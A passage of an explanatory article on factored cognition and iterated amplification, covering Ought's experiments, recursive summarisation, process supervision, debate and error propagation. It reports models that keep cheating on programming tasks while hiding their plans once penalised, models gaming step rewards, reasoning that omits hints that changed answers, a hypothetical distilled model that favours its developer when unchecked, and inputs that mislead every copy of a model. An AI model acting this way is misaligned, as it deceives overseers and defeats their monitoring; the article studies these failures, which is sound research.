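Exercises in a mathematics textbook raise the same problem. By the middle of the book, a reader has solved dozens of easier exercises and has a feel for what might work. People who each see the book for 15 minutes don't have that feel, so they would need to replace it with a written account of every relevant concept and how the concepts relate. Stuhlmüller says it isn't entirely clear to him how to do that. Fact-checking politicians' claims may raise a similar difficulty, because fact-checkers seem to adjust an overall impression as they read and can't always say why.

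He compares the project with early artificial intelligence research, which tried to write down knowledge as explicit rules and mostly failed. He expects to do better mainly because his method can use exponentially large amounts of computation. This again deals with the amount of computation needed, but early researchers also couldn't state the rules behind ordinary understanding, and his argument doesn't address that problem.

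One way to keep unspoken skills is to let people write and read longer messages. In *low-bandwidth* oversight, each person sees perhaps a sentence or two. In *high-bandwidth* oversight, they see detailed questions and long answers, and can use their ordinary judgement. Low bandwidth makes people's behaviour easier to automate and reduces the risk that a strange message leads someone to do something harmful. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are a million possible two-word messages, so a determined team could check how people respond to all of them, but there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word messages, which is too many to check.

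Longer messages are risky even if everyone means well. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, imagines somebody far down the tree who ignores their question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next person passes it up. In an enormous tree with thousands of such messages, the ones that reach the top are the most persuasive, whether or not they are true.

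Stuhlmüller thought the right bandwidth was probably at least slightly higher than in his own examples, and that experiments with people should help determine it. Higher bandwidth makes good splits easier to find, because people can divide work as they normally would, but the supervisor loses some of the assurance that made small, isolated steps attractive.

### Workers who don't understand the work

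At the lowest bandwidth, a person's behaviour might amount to a table that lists a response to each possible message. Stuhlmüller asks whether this would be enough. The workers would then resemble the man in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room as a whole gives sensible replies in Chinese, though the man doesn't understand the language.

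Yudkowsky thinks that any powerful tree would end up like this. He asks how a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of a function without computing it in full. Each member is intelligent but knows only arithmetic and works for a single day, which is long enough to learn algebra but not the calculus that the invention needs. Yudkowsky therefore expects the group to succeed only if its members blindly carry out the steps of some larger program that does the inventing.

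If he is right, the members' good intentions wouldn't protect anyone, because people can apply their values only to things they understand. The man in the Chinese room can't use his taste in food to influence what the room orders at a restaurant, and someone who doesn't understand an invention can't tell whether the group is using it for good or harm.

Christiano replies that harm comes from specific processes that search for ways to achieve a bad goal. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them without creating one. He says he never argued that safe parts guarantee a safe system. He accepts that well-meaning agents could jointly carry out a harmful search that none of them recognises, and says that amplification works only if a group can become more capable without such a search. He describes his disagreement with Yudkowsky as one about whether thinking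 can be split up, and hopes to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expect different results.

This reply sets out what would have to be true for the tree to be safe, but not how the group would arrive at the invention. Yudkowsky's example doesn't show that the group couldn't, though. People with a shared library could write better and better introductions to calculus, and each newcomer would start with the best one so far. This would work only if a good explanation can shorten learning enough. If calculus takes weeks to learn however well someone explains it, nobody limited to one day could understand the result.

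### Problems that need one head

In a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, Wentworth argued in 2022 that ordinary working life already provides the evidence on whether hard judgements can be split. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one, but Wentworth would expect a business owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the two of them together. He says from his own experience at technology companies that a product designer who can program likewise does better than a designer and an engineer working as a pair.

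An engineer who agreed with him explained why this happens. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the software, and only someone who understands both will think of it. The same project will collapse if it is given to 100 people who each have a tenth of the time.

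Wei Dai, a computer engineer who is sceptical of HCH, questioned the comparison with companies. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to people wanting different things. For example, employees exaggerate their contributions, and buyers and sellers hide what they would accept. Copies of one helpful person would have no reason to do this, and in the ideal case a project could use an unlimited number of them for free. Dai asked why these advantages still wouldn't be enough.

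Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though their members mostly did share a goal. A shared house is a more precise example. Early in the Covid pandemic, its residents trusted each other to be honest about the risks they took, yet they spent hours every week negotiating rules. They then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, which greatly reduced the negotiating. The difficulty had been that residents couldn't easily tell how much an activity was worth to someone else, not that anyone was cheating, and the price gave them that information. Dai's point removes office politics from the comparison, but people with the same goal still have to find out what the others know.

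Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a reply that Wentworth accepted. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, whereas a tree made of copies of one model has to be trained on them only once. Developers could therefore work out far more elaborate procedures than any company uses. This is a strong argument that teaching such procedures would be practical. It also gives some hope of finding ways to split hard judgements, because designers could spend years improving one set of instructions. But Wentworth said that if so much depends on this advantage, testing it on people should be a high priority.

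He also doesn't deny that some work splits well, as on assembly lines and in competitive markets. His objection is that a general method has to split every important sub-problem, and a single one that doesn't split can ruin the whole result. That may be overstated, since one person can still attempt that sub-problem whole. The group's answer to it will then be about as good as one person can manage in the time allowed.

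Some of the best ideas come to people who gave up on a puzzle and saw the solution after a night's sleep. Ought lists such puzzles among its hard cases. People can hold very little in mind at any moment, even if these solutions seem to come from considering the whole problem at once. The psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later put it nearer four. So a person who thinks about a problem for years is also doing many small pieces of work, one after another.

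Years of work change a person's memory and habits, so each new step benefits from thousands of earlier ones that they couldn't list. In a tree of questions, each step benefits only from what somebody wrote down. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible where good notes can replace experience.

### Is this research direction promising?

Suppose a chemistry department has to decide whether to spend five years on a new instrument for detecting a rare reaction. One person splits the decision into five questions. Does the reaction matter? Does it really occur? Can the instrument detect it? Could the team build the instrument? Has anyone tried this before?

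The helper who looks into the reaction says yes, based on experiments above 40°C, and the helper who looks into detection says yes, based on tests below 10°C. The person at the top sees two positive answers and recommends a project that may never work. Nobody knows whether the instrument can detect anything at the temperatures where the reaction occurs.

Longer answers would help. Each helper could list the ten most important conditions behind their answer, and other people could look for clashes. Five lists of ten contain 1,000 pairs of conditions from different lists, which would take 250 hours to check at 15 minutes each. But some problems appear only when several conditions combine, and checking all 100,000 ways to take one condition from each list would take 25,000 hours. A chemist who knew the whole subject might notice the temperatures immediately.

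So the judgement can be split, but the work required rises steeply with the number of conditions that interact. Finding a split that takes less work requires somebody to know in advance to ask about temperature. That knowledge is a large part of what makes the chemist's judgement valuable, and a helper without it may leave temperature off the list.

Smaller goals can also help research when the final result isn't assembled from their solutions. Scott Garrabrant helped to develop logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. He first invented systems with one or two of the properties he wanted, then systems with more, and eventually found a way to get them all. The final method has no parts that correspond to the earlier systems, which were useful because of what he learned from them. If strangers had each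 built one separately, the result would have been a collection of systems that didn't fit together.

Most hard judgements probably contain some of both kinds of work. The paper reviewer could ask helpers to trace the data, repeat the calculations and find earlier studies, all of which split about as well as the bus estimate. Suppose this accounts for 24 of her 40 hours, and she needs the other 16 to form an overall view. She could then mark 125 papers a year instead of 50. More helpers wouldn't raise that number, because one person has to do all the work in those 16 hours.

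## What happened when people and language models tried it?

Ought ran experiments to find out how much of a hard problem people can divide in this way. An early experiment used programming, where anyone can check a solution by running the code.

### Ten minutes each

In *relay programming*, a programmer works on a puzzle for ten minutes, writes notes, and passes everything to a stranger, who gets another ten minutes. The game's inventor gave the example of finding the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes. The digits of 41063625, for instance, can make three cubes (345³, 384³ and 405³). He thought he could probably solve the puzzle alone in five hours, but he didn't expect to get far in ten minutes.

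If you sort the digits of those three cubes, you get 01234566 each time. So a program can solve the problem by sorting the digits of every cube and looking for a string that comes up exactly five times. This idea fits in one sentence of notes, but somebody has to think of it during a ten-minute turn.

Before anyone played, Rohin Shah predicted that a relay team would take more than 50 times as long as one person, or about 1,500 turns for a puzzle like this. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was more realistic, though perhaps only because the fifth person would ignore the notes and solve it alone. He later said he had anticipated the results.

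One participant remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the notes took the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when the notes included a specific task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The time limit matters a great deal. If reading the notes takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, so five hours of new work would take 150 turns, or 25 hours. With 30-minute turns, the same work would take 14 turns, or seven hours. Shah said he would have been much more optimistic if each person had had 30 minutes.

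Relay programming was a harsh test of factored cognition because each programmer took over the whole problem instead of answering a small question. Its failure is better evidence about handing work from one person to the next than about breaking a problem into a tree of sub-questions.

### Judging answers instead of producing them

Ought also ran experiments in which people split a task, delegated the pieces and combined the results. In March 2019, it switched from asking participants to produce an answer, such as a list of the nouns in a sentence, to asking them which of two proposed answers was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that tasks of any interesting complexity had needed extremely large trees of subtasks. It adds that judging an answer, such as a completed Sudoku, is often easier than producing one, and that there is little point in rebuilding an expert's answer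 from small pieces if the expert can simply give it.

This change, from *factored generation* to *factored evaluation*, resembles the choice between imitation and approval in iterated amplification.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 100 words. Two experts had read the whole review, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into choosing a wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review.

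The judge could ask up to six questions, which both experts answered. For each question, a new judge with the same reading limit decided which expert's answer to trust and could ask more questions. The process ended when the judges no longer needed to ask anything.

By autumn 2019, more than 60 people were working a combined 150-plus hours a week on these experiments, but Ought had still not shown that the method worked reliably. One tree of questions concerned a single review, which one person could have read in a few minutes. After more than two months, 22 people had completed 195 assignments on its 42 sub-questions, but the top-level question still had no answer.

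The rules were likely to produce trees too large to finish. If every judge asks six questions, three levels of questions need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. So Ought tried a version in which the two experts agreed to explore only one path and conceded the rest. Judges can finish this smaller tree, but the honest expert has to know which path will expose the mistake.

Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing. But many of their strategies depended on the particular rules or on music reviews, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to spend concentrated time on the problem. One promising strategy was for the judge to follow a method the experts recommended for choosing between their answers. This is the same idea as asking somebody else how to split a question, except that one of the experts is trying to mislead the judge.

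### Claims about 49 film reviews

The next experiment was simpler. Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, with up to two levels:

- A one-level argument supported the claim with quotations.
- A two-level argument supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with quotations.

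A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Other participants then judged the steps separately. One might see the main claim and the smaller claims and estimate how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true, while another might see one of the smaller claims with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if the combined estimate for every step was high enough.

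The final analysis covered 49 reviews and 2,722 judgements. Without arguments or quotations, participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones. With two-level arguments and the best settings for combining the estimates, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its overall accuracy was 69%.

Ought chose those settings after trying many possibilities on the same data, so 69% is probably too optimistic. It also published results for other settings. The table shows which percentile of the judges' estimates Ought used for each step. A low percentile gives more weight to sceptical judges.

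| Estimate used for each step | Minimum needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th percentile | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Tossing a coin for each of the 49 claims would give 59% accuracy or better about one time in eight. Ought called the method brittle because participants disagreed widely about the same steps.

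The results also didn't show that a second level helped. One-level arguments reached 65% accuracy with their own best settings, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference from two-level arguments was real. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because factored cognition is supposed to handle harder questions by adding levels.

The mistakes show where the missing context mattered. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation could correct the impression that they were teenagers.

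In another case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. In fact, the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this difference, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals could only be quotations.

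Ought examined the mistakes under the 25th-percentile setting. For eight of the nine false claims that got through, judges had not noticed that important evidence was missing. Longer rebuttals might have helped with these, but the chemistry example had the same problem, since nobody knew to ask about temperature.

Some of the errors came from the test itself. Ought later found that three of the nine claims weren't necessarily false, and that it was unclear whether five of the twelve "true" claims the method rejected were true. Even a perfect evaluator would have disagreed with the experts on some of these.

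### Why Ought turned to tools

Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), said the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned. A larger study with deeper arguments could have shown whether the second level helped. Without one, the results only weakly support factored cognition and don't refute it.

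Ought built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and became a research assistant that finds and summarises papers. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) described factored cognition as "yet unproven", but Ought hoped to automate reasoning gradually, with users correcting the software as it took over more of the work.

Building a product was also a practical choice, because in the earlier experiments choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it. Real users bring tasks they care about and quickly show what fails. They also create pressure to work on whatever they need, which may not settle the hypothesis. Elicit later became an independent company with $9 million in venture funding, according to Ought's *Updates*.

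### Models do the small tasks

Ought had already tried to automate the splitting in 2019, using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Ought trained it to break up questions such as what role the actress who played Martha Alston had in *Finding Nemo*. The system searched Google for each sub-answer and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Other questions were numerical, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, which can be worked out by dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. On these, the model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time.

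In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published a much larger test, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used versions of GPT-3, which could read only a few pages at a time. Software cut a book into passages and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until only one remained.

The method also made the model easier to supervise, because people could check a summary against the short text it came from without reading the whole book. Wu and colleagues trained the model on both human demonstrations and human comparisons.

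"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested recursive summarisation on 40 popular books from 2020 and asked people who had read each book to rate the summaries. Only 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, about the average for human-written summaries, and another 15% scored 5. The summaries often read like lists of events, as you might expect when a model summarises an early chapter without seeing the later ones that show which details matter.

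Book summarisation is still the clearest early success for factored cognition with models, because a good summary requires judgement and has no answer key. But the software split every book in the same simple way, and the model never learned to summarise a whole book in one step.

Ought returned to the idea when better models became available. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues wrote small programs that called a language model several times to answer questions about scientific papers. When a program gave a wrong answer, they checked its intermediate answers to find the step that had failed, then improved that step or split it into smaller ones.

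| Task | Accuracy with less splitting | Accuracy after iterated decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging whether participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains on useful work, and the tasks resemble some of the checks our paper reviewer might hand to helpers. However, people worked out how to split the tasks by studying mistakes, so they needed to know which answers were wrong. The method would be much harder to use on a question such as whether a whole paper is good.

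### Does splitting make the reasoning more honest?

Splitting a question can also make a model's explanation more reliable. A language model can write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, but the answer may not depend on that reasoning. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They compared ordinary chains of thought with two methods that used sub-questions. In one, the model wrote and answered all the sub-questions in a single passage. In the other, which they called factored decomposition, separate copies of the model answered the sub-questions without seeing the original question.

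To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the final answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied much on the reasoning. Factored decomposition was the most faithful method overall, but it was less accurate than ordinary chain of thought.

A copy that can't see the original question can't guess the final answer and write a justification for it, which makes its answers easier to trust. But the copy also lacks context that would help it work out what an ambiguous sub-question means.

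### Supervising steps or results

Ought came to see factored cognition as part of a broader choice about how to train AI. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes between *outcome supervision*, which rewards a system for how good its final results are, and *process supervision*, which trains each step to do a job that people understand. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might clarify the question, search for studies, discard the unreliable ones and summarise the rest. Process supervision would train a model on each of those jobs, while outcome supervision would train the whole system to produce answers that get high ratings.

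Ought considers factored cognition necessary for making a language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise. In *Elicit*, Ought described its own models as trained this way.

There are two main reasons for process supervision. Some outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, arrive too late to train on, and a system rewarded for good-looking results may learn to fake them. Both reasons are strong when people can recognise a good step. But a process can look sensible and still miss the point, as some of the arguments about film reviews did, and a model can learn to write steps that impress the person checking them.

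Ought also worried that outcome supervision would displace more structured methods anyway. Suppose a designer builds a system from separate parts for searching, reading and summarising, then trains them together to improve users' ratings. The ratings will almost always rise, but the parts may stop doing their original jobs. The summary might depend on signals from the search step that people can't interpret. Similar training had already replaced more structured systems in image recognition and language processing.

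In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the best-known experiment on process supervision, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in a model's solutions to maths problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were correct. Each then chose the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each problem. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers.

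This shows that feedback on steps can produce a better judge of solutions, even when correct final answers are available. It doesn't test factored cognition itself, because the people labelling a step could see the problem and the earlier steps. The reward models were also used only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Reasoning models learned from results

The next generation of reasoning models relied heavily on outcome supervision. DeepSeek-R1, which the company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned by trying problems and being rewarded when a verifier accepted its solution. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) note in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* that it learned to plan, reflect and correct itself from a modest amount of training data. DeepSeek said it also tried rewarding individual steps, but had trouble defining a step, judging whether each one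 was correct, and stopping the model from gaming the reward.

So the models learned to split problems without people showing them how. This weakens the case for human demonstrations of splitting on tasks such as maths and programming, where software can check the result. It is much less relevant to designing a transit system or judging a research paper, because checking the result would take the same judgement that is scarce.

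Training on outcomes also doesn't guarantee that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A supervisor reading the written steps would usually not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

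Penalising bad reasoning can make the problem worse. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about its plans. In process supervision, the supervisor therefore needs both a readable explanation and some reason to think that the model has to use the steps it writes down.

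Written reasoning is still useful evidence. A later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning generally caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. The study's difficult tasks may have helped, since a model often needs to write down the steps of a long problem to solve it, whereas it can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without mentioning it. Developers have since replaced the models behind these results, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

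### Splitting work while the model runs

Many recent systems use factored cognition without trying to train a model on the result. They split the work each time somebody asks a question. For example, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025), used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes

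2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to a model made only one move, based on the current position, the previous move and instructions for finding the next one. For every move, the system threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and collected answers until one was three votes ahead. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

This shows that splitting a long task into small steps can make it reliable. But the researchers supplied the method, and each step had one correct answer that depended on very little information. The result supports the claim that any computation can be broken up, a part of the hypothesis that was never controversial.

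*Recursive Language Models*, by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab (2025), gave the model more freedom. The system stored a long text outside the model, much as Ought's proposal did with pointers. The model could write code to search the text, cut it into pieces and use other model calls to answer questions about them. On a task that required comparing many pairs of entries in a long document, GPT-5 scored close to zero by itself and 58% with this system.

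Here the model chose how to split each question. But the tests had known answers, and in the main experiments the helpers couldn't call further helpers, so the trees had only one level below the top. In a 2026 revision, the researchers also trained a small model on records of a larger model using the system. The small model became better at splitting tasks, but it still had to split each new one. Iterated amplification would have trained it to give the final answers directly.

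Developers have applied the same approach to open-ended research. In 2025, Anthropic described a system in which a lead model plans an investigation and has other models search for different parts of the answer. The system scored 90% higher than a single model on the company's own research evaluation. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. The extra computation probably accounts for much of the gain, so we can't tell from this result how much came from splitting the work well.

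### Putting a person back in

These systems mostly leave people out once the work begins. Shi and colleagues tested an arrangement closer to the original idea, in which Google's Gemini split a question into parts and answered the ones it was confident about. A person could edit those answers and fill in the rest. Gemini then split any unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

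Committees of three people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly without help and 64.5% with Gemini's help. The help raised their accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini got right by itself, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. Both changes happened because people followed the model more often.

This may be because the system left participants mainly reviewing a model's work. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in answers to 96% of the sub-questions, and in most sessions it left none for the person to answer. When participants judged detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, their accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 84.9% with it.

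The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result. Still, it suggests that small questions don't automatically make people better overseers. A designer would at least need to test whether people can still catch the model's mistakes when it chooses the questions and suggests the answers.

Mai and colleagues propose training a powerful model to split tasks better. It would divide a task into parts that a model with roughly human abilities can solve and judge. The powerful model would then combine the parts and receive a reward both for good parts and for a correct final result.

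They also give an example of how this could go wrong. An AI system has to book a restaurant that everyone in a group likes. One part asks each person for their favourite restaurants, another finds a restaurant on everyone's list, and a third books a table. Each part works perfectly, but if the system books a table at every listed restaurant before it looks for one they all like, the group ends up with many unwanted reservations.

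Mai and colleagues' *part-to-complete generalization* hypothesis is that good parts will lead to a good whole. They haven't tested it. Their method also assumes that a verifier can check whether the final solution is correct. In the restaurant example, a weak verifier might check only that the group has a table everyone likes, and miss the other bookings.

### Which parts of the proposal have researchers tested?

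The trials differ most in who chose the split and how anyone could tell whether the answer was good.

| Trial | Who chose the split | How researchers checked the answer | Did a model learn to give the group's answer in one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The expert who wrote the argument | An expert who had read the review | No |
| Book summaries | A fixed program | Ratings from people who had read the book | No |
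| Questions about scientific papers | Researchers, after studying mistakes | Known answers | No |
| Tower of Hanoi | Researchers | The rules of the puzzle | No |
| Recursive language models | The model | Known answers | No, but a small model learned to split tasks better |
| People helping Gemini | The model | Known answers | No |

There is now fairly strong evidence that splitting up work while a model runs helps it deal with long texts and long sequences of steps. Models can often choose a useful split themselves. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, which researchers need to measure success.

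There is much less evidence that splitting up a task can produce a better judgement than a capable person could reach alone. Book summarisation came closest to testing this on work without an answer key, and the summaries it produced were usually worse than human ones. Ought's experiments with people didn't show that splitting questions into more levels led to better verdicts.

The full loop of iterated amplification has been tested even less. The 2018 experiments ran it only on algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person, and none of the later trials in the table repeated it on a hard human judgement. Testing it with the paper reviewer would mean training a model on the marks she gives with its help, letting her use the improved model on new papers, and comparing her marks over several rounds with those she gives after forty hours of work.

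## How do errors spread through a chain of sub-answers?

A long piece of reasoning can fail even if almost every step in it is right. Suppose the paper reviewer hands out fifty sub-questions, each helper is right 99% of the time, and her verdict is correct only if all fifty answers are. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

Repeated rounds of amplification make this worse. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, restates an example of Christiano's in which a system makes ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, so at least one does 9.6% of the time. If a new model learned to fail at that rate and the next round combined ten of its decisions, the failure rate would be 63%, and after a third round failure would be almost certain.

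Errors are most dangerous when a single wrong step ruins the conclusion. They do less harm in some questions, such as how many bus drivers a city needs. In that estimate, a wrong figure only shifted the total, and errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

### Asking three helpers instead of one

The obvious remedy is to ask three helpers each sub-question and take the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

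3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance that all fifty steps are right rises to 98.5%. The system that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi relied on votes of this kind.

But this calculation assumes the helpers make mistakes independently. The next table keeps each helper's error rate at 1% and changes only how many of the mistakes all three make together.

| Share of mistakes that all three helpers make together | Chance that all fifty steps are right |
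|---|---|
| None | 98.5% |
| One in ten | 94% |
| Half | 78% |
| All | 61% |

If the helpers share half of their mistakes, even an unlimited number of votes would leave the chance of success at about 78%. Three copies of one model have the same training, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Voting can also make a wrong answer more likely, as when each helper gets a question wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

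### Reliability amplification

Christiano's version of this remedy, *reliability amplification*, deals with a model that usually behaves well but has a small chance of acting as an enemy would. Three copies of the model discuss a question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable, and the software picks at random from those with the most votes.

If each of three copies has a 1% chance of failing, there is about a 3% chance that exactly one fails. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, leaving the overall failure rate at 1%. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on the two sound copies' ability to recognise a good proposal. If they reduce the bad proposal's chance of winning from one in three to one in ten, the overall failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

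Combining the copies' answers by vote is harder when a question has many good answers than when it is a sum. Three good reviewers might each name a different weakness as the most serious one in a paper, so no answer gets a majority. In Christiano's extreme case, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't judge each other's answers at all. The failure rate then stays at 1% however many copies take part. Plans with many steps are also difficult, because choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that only that copy may understand. And if the bad copy is much cleverer than the others, it may persuade them.

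Voting also has to remove errors faster than amplification adds them. Suppose that two sound copies always outvote a bad one, which is the best case, and that each round combines ten answers, all of which must be right.

| Failure rate at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 7% | 13% |

The two effects balance at a failure rate of about 3.5%. The system gets more reliable with each round if it starts below that rate, and less reliable if it starts above it. Real copies would sometimes fail to agree on the good proposal, so they would have to start from a lower failure rate. The discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent on the question. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that the gains would outweigh these drawbacks.

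Training on approval gives some protection against errors without voting. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a wildly wrong rating 1% of the time, an action's average rating changes by at most 0.01. A model trained to get high ratings should still avoid actions that the overseer usually rates very badly.

### Inputs that mislead everyone

Some errors come from the input rather than from chance. Suppose a paper contains a passage that persuades any copy of the model that reads it to recommend publication. One helper reads the passage and includes it in a sub-answer, which misleads the next helper up the tree. Asking three copies won't help, because the passage works on all of them.

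Christiano's response is *security amplification*, which tries to make such inputs so hard to find that nobody comes across them in practice. If each helper reads only a short piece of text, the software splits a long attack before anyone sees it. The attack would have to still work after being split, and each further level of splitting should make the simplest working attack more complex.

Christiano's procedure, *meta-execution*, has a group of helpers work out one agent's response by passing around short messages and pointers. He later wrote that this clearly can't work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible. One problem is that such a group can run any program. An attacker could therefore supply text that leads the group through a harmful program step by step, without any helper reading anything persuasive.

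### Right answers in training, wrong aim afterwards

Distillation can fail even when the model matches every training example. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 of the reviewer's marks and reproduces them all. It may have learned to judge papers as she does, or it may have learned to copy her marks while pursuing another aim, such as favouring papers that praise its developer whenever no one is likely to check. If these two models would give different marks to only one paper in a million, there is about a 1% chance that the training set contains such a paper.

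Checking the tree of sub-questions doesn't help much because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a distilled model generally won't reach its answers by following the tree's steps.

| What goes wrong | Example | What splitting the question can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A helper misreads the size of a sample | Other helpers can repeat the step, which works if their mistakes are independent |
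| Harmful input | A passage in the paper persuades its readers to recommend publication | Each helper reads less, but the group may still carry out harmful instructions |
| A distilled model with a different aim | The model copies the reviewer in training and favours its developer later | Very little directly, though a better-assisted overseer may be better at examining the model |

In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano says that the method is intended to prevent intentional catastrophic actions, not really catastrophic mistakes. Users can deal with an honest but fallible model by keeping it away from decisions where a mistake would be a disaster. The last row of the table therefore matters most for his purposes, but splitting helps least there. He relies instead on careful training and checking of each new model.

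### Following one path through the tree

Mistakes and lies in the tree's answers are easier to catch if someone has a reason to look for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true, useful information.

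In some versions of debate, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims and the opponent attacks the one that seems weakest. They then argue about that claim alone, and repeat the process until they reach a claim a person can check. The tree described earlier, with three sub-questions per person and five levels below the top, needed 364 consultations. A debate would follow a single path through that tree and cover only six questions, one at each level.

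*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater submits a large software change, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step. The opponent objects to a step that uses a shared library, and the first debater cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to check the version number.

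In iterated amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each sub-question. In a debate, a debater with a stake in the main question answers the sub-questions, so the judge depends on the opponent to expose false answers. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, which requires unlimited computing power, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a very wide range of questions, including some that would take a computer impractically long to work through.

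### Debates about physics problems

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano at OpenAI reported in *Debate update* what happened when people played the AI debaters. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions correctly in a test of attention and reasoning, and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

The dishonest debaters found several ways to exploit the rules, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them.

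| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and the next round deals with one of them |
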